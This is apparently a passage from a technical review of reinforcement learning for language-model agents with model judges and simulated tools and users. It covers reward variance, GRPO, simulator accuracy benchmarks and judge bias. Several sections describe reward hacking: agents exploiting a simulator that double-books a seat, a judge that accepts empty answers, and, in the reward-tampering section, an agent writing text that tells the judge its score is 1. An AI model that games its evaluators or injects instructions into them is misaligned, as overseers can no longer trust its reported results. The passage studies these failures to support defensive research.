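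The variance depends on the agent as well as the reward model. In Razin and colleagues' proof, one reward model gives a high score only to a particular good output, and another does the same for a different good output. An agent that almost never produces the rewarded output gets the same low score almost every time and learns almost nothing. In the flight task, one judge might accept only a direct change of booking and another only a cancellation followed by a new purchase. Two equally good agents that favor different methods would then need different judges. The proofs of these comparisons assume that each possible output has its own adjustable parameter, which is not true of a real language model. The lower bound on time does not need this assumption.

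In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with six reward models. Variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the early improvement in true reward, while accuracy on the agent's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was an artificial model with perfect accuracy and very low variance. In a repeat with Pythia-1B, the correlation for variance alone fell to 0.41. A reward model with high variance can also still be biased. In the paired-model experiments below, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but little or no advantage in true reward.

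### What GRPO's rescaling changes

GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so it removes some of the effect of low variance. How much it removes depends on why the variance is low.

If a judge gives every attempt a slightly different score on a compressed scale, GRPO expands the differences. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two attempts per task, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 then produce the same update as 0.9 and 0.1. Training with Razin and colleagues' perfectly accurate reward model was slow because they had shrunk its scores a thousandfold on half the prompts, so GRPO should remove most of that slowdown.

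If a judge gives 0 or 1 and almost always gives 0, rescaling helps much less. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with rescaling, the update for a group of binary rewards is proportional to the group's standard deviation. Without rescaling, it would be proportional to the variance. At an acceptance rate of 1%, the standard deviation is about 20% of its maximum and the variance about 4%. But at that rate, about 92% of groups of eight contain no accepted attempt and so contribute nothing to the update. The claim that different agents need different reward sources therefore still holds with rescaling, because it concerns outputs that an agent hardly ever produces.

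*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that rescaling amplifies noise most on prompts with low reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that rescaling harms training when rewards are noisy and close together. If eight attempts are about equally good and a judge scores them from 1 to 100, rescaling turns small random differences between the scores into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. It also enlarges small biases in the scores, which, unlike random errors, don't average out.

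Razin and colleagues repeated part of their work with GRPO. The original runs used RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the improvement in true reward, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Algorithm | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | RLOO | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.108 |
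| Pythia-1B | GRPO | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RLOO | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 0.281 | 0.274 | 0.290 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | RLOO | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | GRPO | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.140 |

Under GRPO, the choice of reward model made little difference to the two Llama agents, but Pythia gained about twice as much from GRM-Gemma-2-2B as from GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. Variance cannot explain this gap, since the two reward models were equally accurate on Pythia's outputs and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the higher variance. These runs used two attempts per task, where rescaling has its most extreme effect. They did not include the artificial slow reward model, so the central claim about accurate but slow rewards remains untested under GRPO.

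The table is also weak evidence about whether agents learn more from reward models of their own family. Under RLOO, both Llama agents learned most from a Llama-based reward model (RM-Tulu-V2-8B is also Llama-based). However, the larger Pythia-2.8B also learned most from GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, and the reward models differed in size and training as well as family.

### A worked example of shared errors

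Suppose an agent is right on 60% of its attempts, and compare three imaginary judges:

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Wrong share of rewarded answers | Right but unrewarded, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 95% | 10% | 6.6% | 3% |
| Shares the agent's errors | 95% | 40% | 21.9% | 3% |
| Unrelated, misreads the form | 80% | 10% | 7.7% | 12% |

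Suppose 60% of the agent's answers are right, and a judge that shares the agent's errors rewards 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers then make up 0.16/0.73, or about 22%, of the answers it rewards. The unrelated judge in this example rewards far fewer wrong answers but fails to reward a fifth of the right ones.

Under the simplified update, the agent's accuracy initially improves in proportion to the gap between the two acceptance rates. A perfect judge has a gap of 100 points, and these judges have gaps of 85, 55 and 70. The agent therefore improves most slowly with the judge that has shared errors, and GRPO's rescaling does not change the order. But the order depends on the acceptance rates. If that judge accepted 25% of wrong answers instead of 40%, its gap would match the unrelated judge's.

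The average also doesn't show which wrong answers the judge accepts. If the judge accepts 40% of every kind, right answers always earn more reward, and the agent keeps improving. But the average is also 40% if the judge always accepts one kind of error that makes up a third of the wrong answers, and accepts the others 10% of the time. That error then earns more reward than a right answer. Under the simplified update, the agent's accuracy rises from 60% to about 78% as the other errors disappear, then falls towards zero as the accepted error takes over. The acceptance rate climbs from 73% towards 100% throughout, so the training reward doesn't reveal the fall in accuracy.

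### The case against a related judge and the case against an unrelated one

The argument that a related judge shares the agent's blind spots runs as follows:

1. Models with a common base or common training data tend to make the same mistakes.
2. A judge that would give a certain wrong answer itself is more likely to accept that answer from the agent.
3. The agent's own errors are therefore the ones that a related judge is most likely to miss, and training makes accepted errors more common.

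Whether related models make the same mistakes is an empirical question, and researchers have measured how correlated their errors are. Models from different families may also share many mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same public text. If so, using a model from a different family would help less than the argument suggests.

Some evidence suggests that a model prone to a mistake is also prone to accepting it when judging another model's answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys evidence that a language model's ability to judge answers is closely related to its own reasoning ability, especially in mathematics and coding. But a judge with extra information can reject mistakes it would otherwise make itself. TRUSTEE's judge is given the user's hidden price limit, so it can reject a $140 fare that the same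 model would have chosen without that limit. Shared blind spots should therefore matter most when the judge has no information that the agent lacks.

Wang and colleagues' formula needs a small change to describe these errors because its bias term depends only on the response. A shared misconception also depends on the task, since an answer that is wrong under one airline's rules may be right under another's.

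The opposing argument is that an unrelated judge misreads the agent's outputs:

1. Model families differ in how they lay out reasoning, call tools and present answers.
2. Judges are less accurate on unfamiliar forms.
3. These mistakes are mostly rejections of valid work.
4. An unrelated judge therefore leaves good attempts unrewarded and separates them less clearly from bad ones.

There is reasonable evidence that reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar outputs. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, many get worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, a reward model trained only on other models' outputs ranked 76.2% of pairs correctly on such outputs but only 58.7% on the agent's. One trained only on the agent's outputs ranked 66.0% correctly on the agent's. This shows the value of training on the agent's outputs,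 but it doesn't show that a reward model from the agent's family would be more accurate. A prompted judge trained on text from many sources may lose less accuracy when the format is new.

The weakest premise is that a judge will usually reject a solution it misreads. A judge that can't follow a long solution might just as easily accept it because it sounds competent. In that case, an unrelated judge would wrongly accept some solutions as well as wrongly reject others.

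The two arguments are compatible, since a pairing could suffer from either problem or both, but the problems have different effects over time. If a judge rejects a valid format, the agent can switch to one that the judge accepts, which does little harm if only the format changes. But if a judge accepts an error, training makes that error more common. False acceptance is therefore more dangerous, unless the judge rejects so much valid work that the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

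Deciding between them takes a gold check and judges of similar ability from both the agent's family and other families. The useful measurements, repeated during training along with the reward variance, are:

- **Acceptance rates on the agent's own outputs**, separately for right answers and for each kind of wrong answer. A related judge with shared blind spots should accept more of the agent's wrong answers, and an unrelated judge that misreads them should reject more of the right ones.
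- **Acceptance of the judge's own mistakes.** If the judge solves each task itself first, researchers can check whether it accepts wrong answers more often when they match its own.
- **The effect of rewriting.** If an unrelated judge rejects fewer right answers once someone has put them into a neutral format, the format caused the rejections.

Acceptance rates measured before training only partly predict which errors the agent will learn, because that also depends on how often the agent already produces each accepted error.

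### When the agent's text influences the judge

The cases so far assume a fixed but imperfect judge that the agent learns to exploit. In reward tampering, the agent instead interferes with the process that produces the reward or with the information it uses. Everitt and colleagues (2017) gave an early model of this, a "corrupted reward channel" in which the reward the agent receives can differ from the true reward.

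When the judge is a language model, an agent can tamper with the evaluation by writing ordinary text. The judge receives its criteria and the agent's trajectory in the same prompt, and nothing guarantees that it will treat the trajectory only as evidence and not as instructions. A false claim that the flight was changed may mislead the judge about the facts. A sentence in the final report stating that the evaluation is already complete and the correct score is 1 may change how the judge applies its criteria. Neither sentence would affect a program that compares a booking with a stored answer.

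The training algorithm reinforces any sentence that earns a reward, whether it is a false claim or an instruction to the judge. The agent doesn't need to plan any manipulation, because it only has to produce such a sentence once by chance and have the judge accept it. A false claim has to fit the task, but an instruction that works on the judge might earn the full reward on any task, whether or not the agent did any work.

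The agent can also affect the evidence. If it asserts in a tool call that the customer has already paid, a simulator like those in Simia-RL and TRUSTEE may return a record that confirms the payment. That record then appears to the judge to be independent support for the claim. With a real database, the assertion would not change the record unless the agent had permission to edit it. Similarly, the agent may persuade a simulated user to express satisfaction.

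Gao and colleagues call active manipulation of the proxy "adversarial Goodhart", a term from an earlier classification of the ways optimizing a measure can undermine it. They thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could. A smooth curve from early training would then be a poor guide to later behavior, because the agent could quickly go from never using an effective instruction to using it on nearly every task.

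## Tests of how faithfully language models simulate tools and users

What an agent can gain from a simulator's errors depends on how common those errors are and which actions trigger them. Researchers have measured both without any training. To test simulated tools, they compare the simulator's prediction with the result of running real code. To test simulated users, they have people and language models play the same customer in conversations with the same agent.

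### Predicting what a tool call changes

EnvSimBench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests simulators on one tool call at a time. The simulator receives the full state of the environment before the call (every record in a booking database, for instance), the call itself and the tool's code. It must predict the tool's reply and list every change to the stored state. Liu and colleagues ran the code to get the correct answers, so the scoring does not depend on a language model.

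Feedback Match is the share of simulated replies identical to the real ones. Config Match is the share of calls for which Apply(s, Δ) = s′, where s is the state before the call, Δ is the predicted list of changes and s′ is the true state afterwards. A prediction with even one wrong field counts as wrong.

The 400 test calls come from 167 environments. A hundred change nothing, because they fail or only read data, and the other 300 make one to twelve changes. The table gives the scores in per cent. The last row is for a small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the purpose.

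| Simulator | State: no change | State: 1–2 changes | State: 3–6 changes | State: 7–12 changes | State: all 400 calls | Reply: the 300 changing calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 22 | 8.5 | 4 | 32.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 46 | 17.0 | 24 | 42.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 40 | 17.5 | 26 | 42.0 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 48 | 17.5 | 18 | 42.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 40 | 12.0 | 16 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
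| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 50 | 16.0 | 22 | 41.8 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 44 | 14.0 | 28 | 41.0 | 81.7 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 99 | 58 | 23.5 | 12 | 45.3 | 80.0 |

All seven general models almost always recognised when a call changed nothing. On calls that did change something, the best model predicted the new state correctly 23% of the time and the worst 10%. Accuracy was between 36% and 72% for a single change, but no model got above 4% for five changes. Accuracy partly recovered at seven or more changes because of repetitive updates, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, where every change follows the same pattern. Accuracy fell similarly on a larger set of 1,300 calls, from 53–81% for one change to 1–6% for five. When the models reasoned before answering, their accuracy on state-changing calls was between 19% and 25%.

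Many of the errors were omissions. For calls that should have made three or more changes, including creating a new record, the models left out the new record in 68% to 79% of failed predictions. In other errors, the models applied rules that didn't exist. When asked to simulate a call that logged three valid wildlife sightings, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 all rejected it on the ground that ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid.

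Exact matching makes the test stricter than training requires. Some calls store the current time, which no model can predict and which hardly matters in a simulated environment. Liu and colleagues give figures for six models, and such values appear in 23% to 28% of those models' failed calls with three or more changes. But even if all of those failures counted as correct, the best of the six would get only about 42% of calls with three or more changes right. The reply score is less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored poorly on it mainly because it left out the standard wrapper around each message, and the more detailed error messages that may have helped Simia-RL's agents would also count as wrong.

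In other respects, EnvSimBench is easier than simulation during training. It supplies a correct state for every call, whereas the simulators in Simia-RL and TRUSTEE don't have the tools' code and must infer the current state from the conversation, so one mistake can lead to more.

### How a forgotten seat becomes a wrong reward

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move two travellers to Saturday's flight, which has one seat left. The agent should report that the flight cannot take both.

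1. The agent searches for seats, and the simulator returns one, 14C.
2. The agent books 14C for the first traveller. In a real system, this would create a booking, mark the seat as taken, reduce the number of free seats to zero, cancel the old booking and charge a card. The simulator writes a perfectly good confirmation.
3. The agent searches again for the second traveller. The simulator has lost track of the sale and lists 14C as free.
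4. The agent books 14C a second time and gets a second confirmation.
5. The judge sees two confirmations that match the customer's request and returns a reward of 1.

A real reservation system would have refused the second booking. In another attempt at the same task, the agent may correctly tell the customer that only one seat is left, and the judge gives it 0 for failing to move both travellers. If one attempt in a group books the seat twice and the rest get 0, GRPO makes the double booking more likely and the honest answer less likely.

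The confirmation in step 2 makes this error hard to catch. Liu and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got the state wrong on calls with three or more changes, 50% to 64% of their replies were still exactly right. Neither the agent nor the judge would have noticed the error at that point. A careful judge could still find the contradiction later, since both sales of 14C are in the record. Liu and colleagues did not train an agent or measure rewards, so it is unknown how often a judge misses such errors.

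If the simulator instead invents a rule and refuses a valid booking, a correct attempt gets no reward, and the agent may learn to work around that rule.

### A simulator with the state and code in its prompt

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose writing the current state and the tool's code into the prompt at every step and fine-tuning a small model to use them. They trained Qwen3-4B on 6,230 examples, mixed so that failed calls, calls that changed nothing and complex updates were all well represented. A version trained only on state-changing calls got every reply wrong when a call failed or changed nothing.

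The fine-tuned model beat the best general model by up to 10 points on calls with one to four changes. On calls with seven or more changes, it did worse than every general model except DeepSeek-V3.2. Its overall lead of 3 points amounts to 12 calls out of 400. The fuller prompt is not enough alone, since the seven general models had it too.

Liu and colleagues also used the small model in EnvScaler, which generates tool environments automatically. This raised the number of environments that passed a quality check from 191 to 204 and, they report, cut costs by over 90%. They acknowledge that the quality check overlaps with the model's training data, which makes this evidence partly circular.

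A developer who has a tool's code can usually run it and get the right state every time, so simulators are most useful for systems whose code the developer does not have. A remedy that depends on the code is least available for those systems. It may be easier to keep a few important facts, such as the number of free seats, in ordinary software and let the language model write only the replies.

### Strong agents as simulators

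Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *OCCUBENCH* that the best agent was not the best simulator, so developers can't rely on existing agent leaderboards to choose a simulator. The benchmark has 382 tasks from 100 professional scenarios, such as emergency triage and hotel pricing, and a language model writes every tool reply. That model's prompt contains the environment's rules, the tools, the starting state and notes such as "remaining_inventory decreases after each booking". After the start, the state exists only in the conversation.

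Eight agents attempted the tasks with three simulators. On average, they completed 67.9% of the tasks when Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. As an agent, however, GPT-5.2 performed best with all three simulators.

This comparison favours Gemini 3 Flash because Hu and colleagues used it to simulate the environments when they created the tasks and checked that each was solvable. A different simulator may fill in an unstated detail differently but still reasonably, making the expected solution impossible. Qwen 3.5 Plus came close to Gemini's result, so this advantage can't fully explain GPT-5.2's result.

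The three examples of GPT-5.2's failures are mixed evidence:

- In a hospital task, it invented two empty rooms. The agent put a patient in one of them instead of the room that the scoring rules required. This is a plain simulator error.
- In a retail task, it refused a return because the 30-day window had passed. The task did not ask for that check, but the order's delivery date was in 2023 and GPT-5.2 took the year to be 2026.
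- In a support task, it left a tier 2 database specialist out of a staff list. Hu and colleagues count this as an omission, but in the transcript they print, the agent had asked only for staff of tier 3 or above.

GPT-5.2 may therefore be both stricter and less accurate than the other simulators. EnvSimBench similarly found that DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest state accuracy despite competitive scores on standard reasoning benchmarks, so developers have to test a model's simulation accuracy directly.

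Hu and colleagues consider their benchmark reliable with a capable simulator because the same agent did better with both Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 24 of 28 pairs of agents. By their figures, GPT-5.2 matched Gemini 3 Flash in 21 of the 28, even though agents failed most tasks when GPT-5.2 was the simulator, so a poor simulator can evidently still produce similar rankings. Poor simulation does more harm in training, because GRPO compares single attempts and penalizes the agent's actions in a failed attempt even when the simulator caused the failure.

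Agents are also bad at noticing silent errors, such as the forgotten seat. When Hu and colleagues had the simulator return visible faults such as timeouts, the average completion rate of nine agents fell from 67.5% to 62.6%. It fell to 53.4% when the simulator returned incomplete data with no warning.

### Simulated customers compared with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with real people. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with three people per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent in both cases was GPT-5.2, which succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

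Part of the reason is how the simulated customers talk. The table compares GPT-4o with the human participants, as a percentage of messages.

| Kind of message | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Switches to a different approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Simulated customers also tend to give everything at once. A simulator may open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, where a person would just ask for help with a return. When something goes wrong, people complain, and simulators politely try something else. An agent that trains with such customers gets little practice at drawing out missing information. (The counts rely on word lists and are approximate, and the participants were paid to play a role, so real customers may differ further.)

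In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with real people. They used GPT-4o as the agent and chose 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, sorted by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. They then recruited participants in groups defined by country and, within the United States, by dialect and age, with about 40 people in most groups. With American participants, GPT-4o succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

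The first of these results may be partly regression to the mean. Tasks chosen because they failed all five attempts will usually have a somewhat higher success rate when repeated, even with simulated users. New simulated runs would have measured the size of this effect. The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is harder to explain this way and agrees with the larger study.

Simulation also hid differences between people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results matched the second group less well. Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed the failure to the user alone in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones. An agent trained in simulation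 would therefore encounter fewer of the misunderstandings that real customers cause. An earlier study, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), likewise found consistent differences between people and simulated users.

Some systems take the reward from the simulated user's own opinion, which tends to be too generous. Zhou and colleagues asked people and GPT-5.1 to rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, though it was slightly stricter in judging whether the task was complete.

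A rule-based reward did not match people's opinions either. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both the check and the participants can be wrong, because the check cannot recognise a proper refusal or an alternative solution, and a customer can't see whether the agent changed the correct record.

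### Models trained to play users

Chat models learn to be helpful and clear, which makes them unconvincing as impatient customers. Instructions alone do not reliably fix this. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect how people behave, some features moved closer to the human ones, but the model's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with targeted instructions, such as to limit politeness, which reduced the error for some groups.

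The alternative is to train a model on what users write. Early versions sounded more natural but lost track of the task. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised models, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2 for similarity, compared with 76.0 for the best general model and 92.7 for agreement between groups of people. The agent succeeded less often with these four models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the models' failure to follow their instructions.

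Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on users' messages from real chat logs, then trained it with GRPO. The reward combined a judge's estimate of how much of the task the simulated user had conveyed and a score from a discriminator, a small classifier for telling real users' messages from simulated ones. The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, produced usable conversations for 46.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol conveyed its tasks well but passed the naturalness test only 10.2% of the time.

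That test is lenient because a conversation passes if any one of three classifiers labels it as human. Even so, more than half of UserLM-2.0's conversations failed at least one requirement. Human readers are a better standard. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) had 360 people guess which of two replies a real person had written, and describes the replies of GPT-5 and a large Qwen model as wordy, hedged and assistant-like.

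Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, examine whether simulated users make a task as hard as real users do. They trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on human conversations, including a set in which people had recorded why they sent each message. They then used reinforcement learning to reward 13 realistic behaviours, such as withholding a requirement, gradually changing the goal or refusing to clarify. On τ-bench, they report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human users and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three leading commercial models as users. With simulators trained for the role, the success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with human users.

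The human figure needs some caution because it is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused it, some of the 20-point gap reflects a better agent rather than easier customers. They also found that agents trained with their simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested on nine user models that neither group had trained with. All nine were simulated, so this result shows that their agents adapted less narrowly to one simulator, but only suggests that people would notice a difference.

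### Actions that the tests leave out

These studies measure fidelity on ordinary behaviour. The calls in EnvSimBench came from a GPT-4o-mini agent trying out each environment, and the agents in OccuBench and the user studies had not trained against the simulators being tested. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so simulator errors that are rare in these tests can become common if agents are rewarded for triggering them.

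Suppose an agent leaves out the payment details in one booking call in a thousand, and the simulator wrongly confirms each of those bookings. In a test on ordinary calls, this error would lower the simulator's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But if skipping payment makes the task easier to finish, training will make the omission common, and the simulator's accuracy on the calls it receives will fall even though the simulator hasn't changed.

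Gul and colleagues saw this happen to their discriminator. When they kept it fixed, the user model reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, the opposite of what people do. So they retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the model's latest conversations. Later experiments have also shown agents exploiting simulated users.

A more relevant test of a tool simulator would collect the calls an agent makes at several stages of training, then compare the simulator's outputs with those of real code. A test of simulated users would need people to talk to the trained agent, because a second simulator may have the same weaknesses the agent learned to exploit in the first.

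## Tests of how often judges accept wrong answers and favour related models

The judge can return the wrong reward even when every simulated reply is accurate. Researchers can test for this without training an agent by giving a judge answers they already know to be right or wrong. The most important measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers of a given kind that the judge marks as correct, because GRPO reinforces whatever the judge accepts. Other tests check whether judges are more lenient towards models from their own family.

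### Answers with no content

Judging should be easiest when the judge has the correct answer and only needs to compare it with the agent's. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave 12 judges a question, a reference answer and a response that contained no part of a solution, so every acceptance was an error. They tested ten such responses on five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. The table compares ten of the judges, in per cent, and its last column shows their accuracy on VerifyBench, a public set of ordinary answers with human labels.

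| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 92.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 95.7 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | 95.0 |
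| Master-RM-32B | 0.8 | 5.4 | 95.2 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.5 |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers more than four times as often. Ordinary test sets contain few empty answers, so accuracy on them doesn't reflect this weakness. A later audit also found that accuracy measured in advance did not predict which judges agents would exploit. Averages can also hide the weakness, as with General-Verifier, a model built to judge answers. It accepted 9.7% of empty answers overall, but on a set of competition problems it accepted one particular empty answer 87% of the time.

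Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer wrong answers. Within the Qwen2.5 series, the smallest model had the lowest acceptance rate, but its verdicts barely agreed with human ones. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, was low at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

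Removing the question from the prompt worked better, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question starts solving it and then credits the response with its own solution. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to interpret the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues built the Master-RM judges by fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on 160,000 judged answers and 20,000 responses without substance that were labelled as wrong. None of the ten test responses was in the training data. Multi-sub RM has the same 7-billion-parameter base model as Master-RM-7B but was trained only on the original 160,000 examples. It accepted 1.1% of the empty answers, compared with 12.6% for the base model and 0.1% for Master-RM-7B. Ordinary training as a judge therefore seems to account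 for most of the improvement, although the specialised judges also used their own prompts.

A judge that rejects an empty response may still accept a detailed but mistaken argument, and in systems such as TRUSTEE the judge has no reference answer to check the argument against.

### Favouritism, quality and uncertainty

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, measured it with news summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In one test, the judge saw its own summary beside another and chose which was better; in the other, it rated single summaries from one to five. They showed the judge each pair in both orders because the order alone often decided the choice. Swapping the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25%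 of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether language models favour their own summaries. If GPT-4 and Llama 2 judge the same pairs of summaries, one by each model, and neither favours itself, the share of GPT-4's votes for GPT-4 and the share of Llama 2's votes for Llama 2 should add up to about 1, whichever model writes better. The sum was above 1 for every pair of judges. They also fine-tuned judges to recognise their own writing, and the better the judges recognised it, the more they favoured it. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it. Each judge could also prefer the qualities it tends to produce, without recognising the text as its own.

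*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers to distinguish harmful self-preference from legitimate self-preference, in which a judge prefers its own answer because it is right. Strong models favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were right. But when their answers were wrong, strong models tended to choose them more often than weak models chose their own wrong answers.

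*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of three other models as the standard of quality for open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. This method would not detect any bias those models share with the judge.

Uncorrected scores are an unreliable measure of self-preference because they mix favouritism with real differences in quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own outputs 1.09 points higher than other models' outputs, GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappears with controls.

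Uncertainty is another source of confusion. A judge that got a question wrong may later choose its own wrong answer over a right one, either because it favours itself or because it can't tell which is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and calculated

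Δ = s(own wrong answer) − s(other model's wrong answer)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over the same right one. On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers 30.0% of the time, which looks like strong self-preference. But Δ was −6.5 points, so it voted for other models' wrong answers even more often.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Their introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, but their abstract uses the same number for something else, so the individual results are a safer guide. For the Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, they were:

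| Judge's size (parameters) | Votes for its own inferior answer (%) | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 |

Larger judges chose their own inferior answers less often, but a larger share of their remaining errors was specific to their own answers. The small judges were close to guessing. On this dataset, three other models decided which answer was inferior, so the larger judges may sometimes have been right to disagree with them.

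A judge may accept an agent's wrong answer because it favours a related model or because it is unsure. The agent earns the same reward in training either way, but the remedies differ. Using a judge from another model family could reduce favouritism, whereas reducing uncertainty requires a more capable judge or more information, such as the hidden goal that TRUSTEE's judge receives. The two problems can occur together, because a judge related to the agent is likely to be uncertain about the questions the agent gets wrong.

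### Preference for a whole family

Developers can prevent a judge from favouring its own outputs by using a different model from the agent, but that model may still belong to the agent's family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare responses from every pair of those families. No judge saw its own outputs.

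Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias towards its own model family by comparing its support for that family's responses with the support from the other three judges. Qwen's responses won 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families therefore gained 7.6 percentage points from their own judge, compared with 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would have confused bias with response quality. The Qwen judge appeared strongly biased by that measure and the Yi judge hardly at all, but Qwen also wrote the best responses and Yi the worst.

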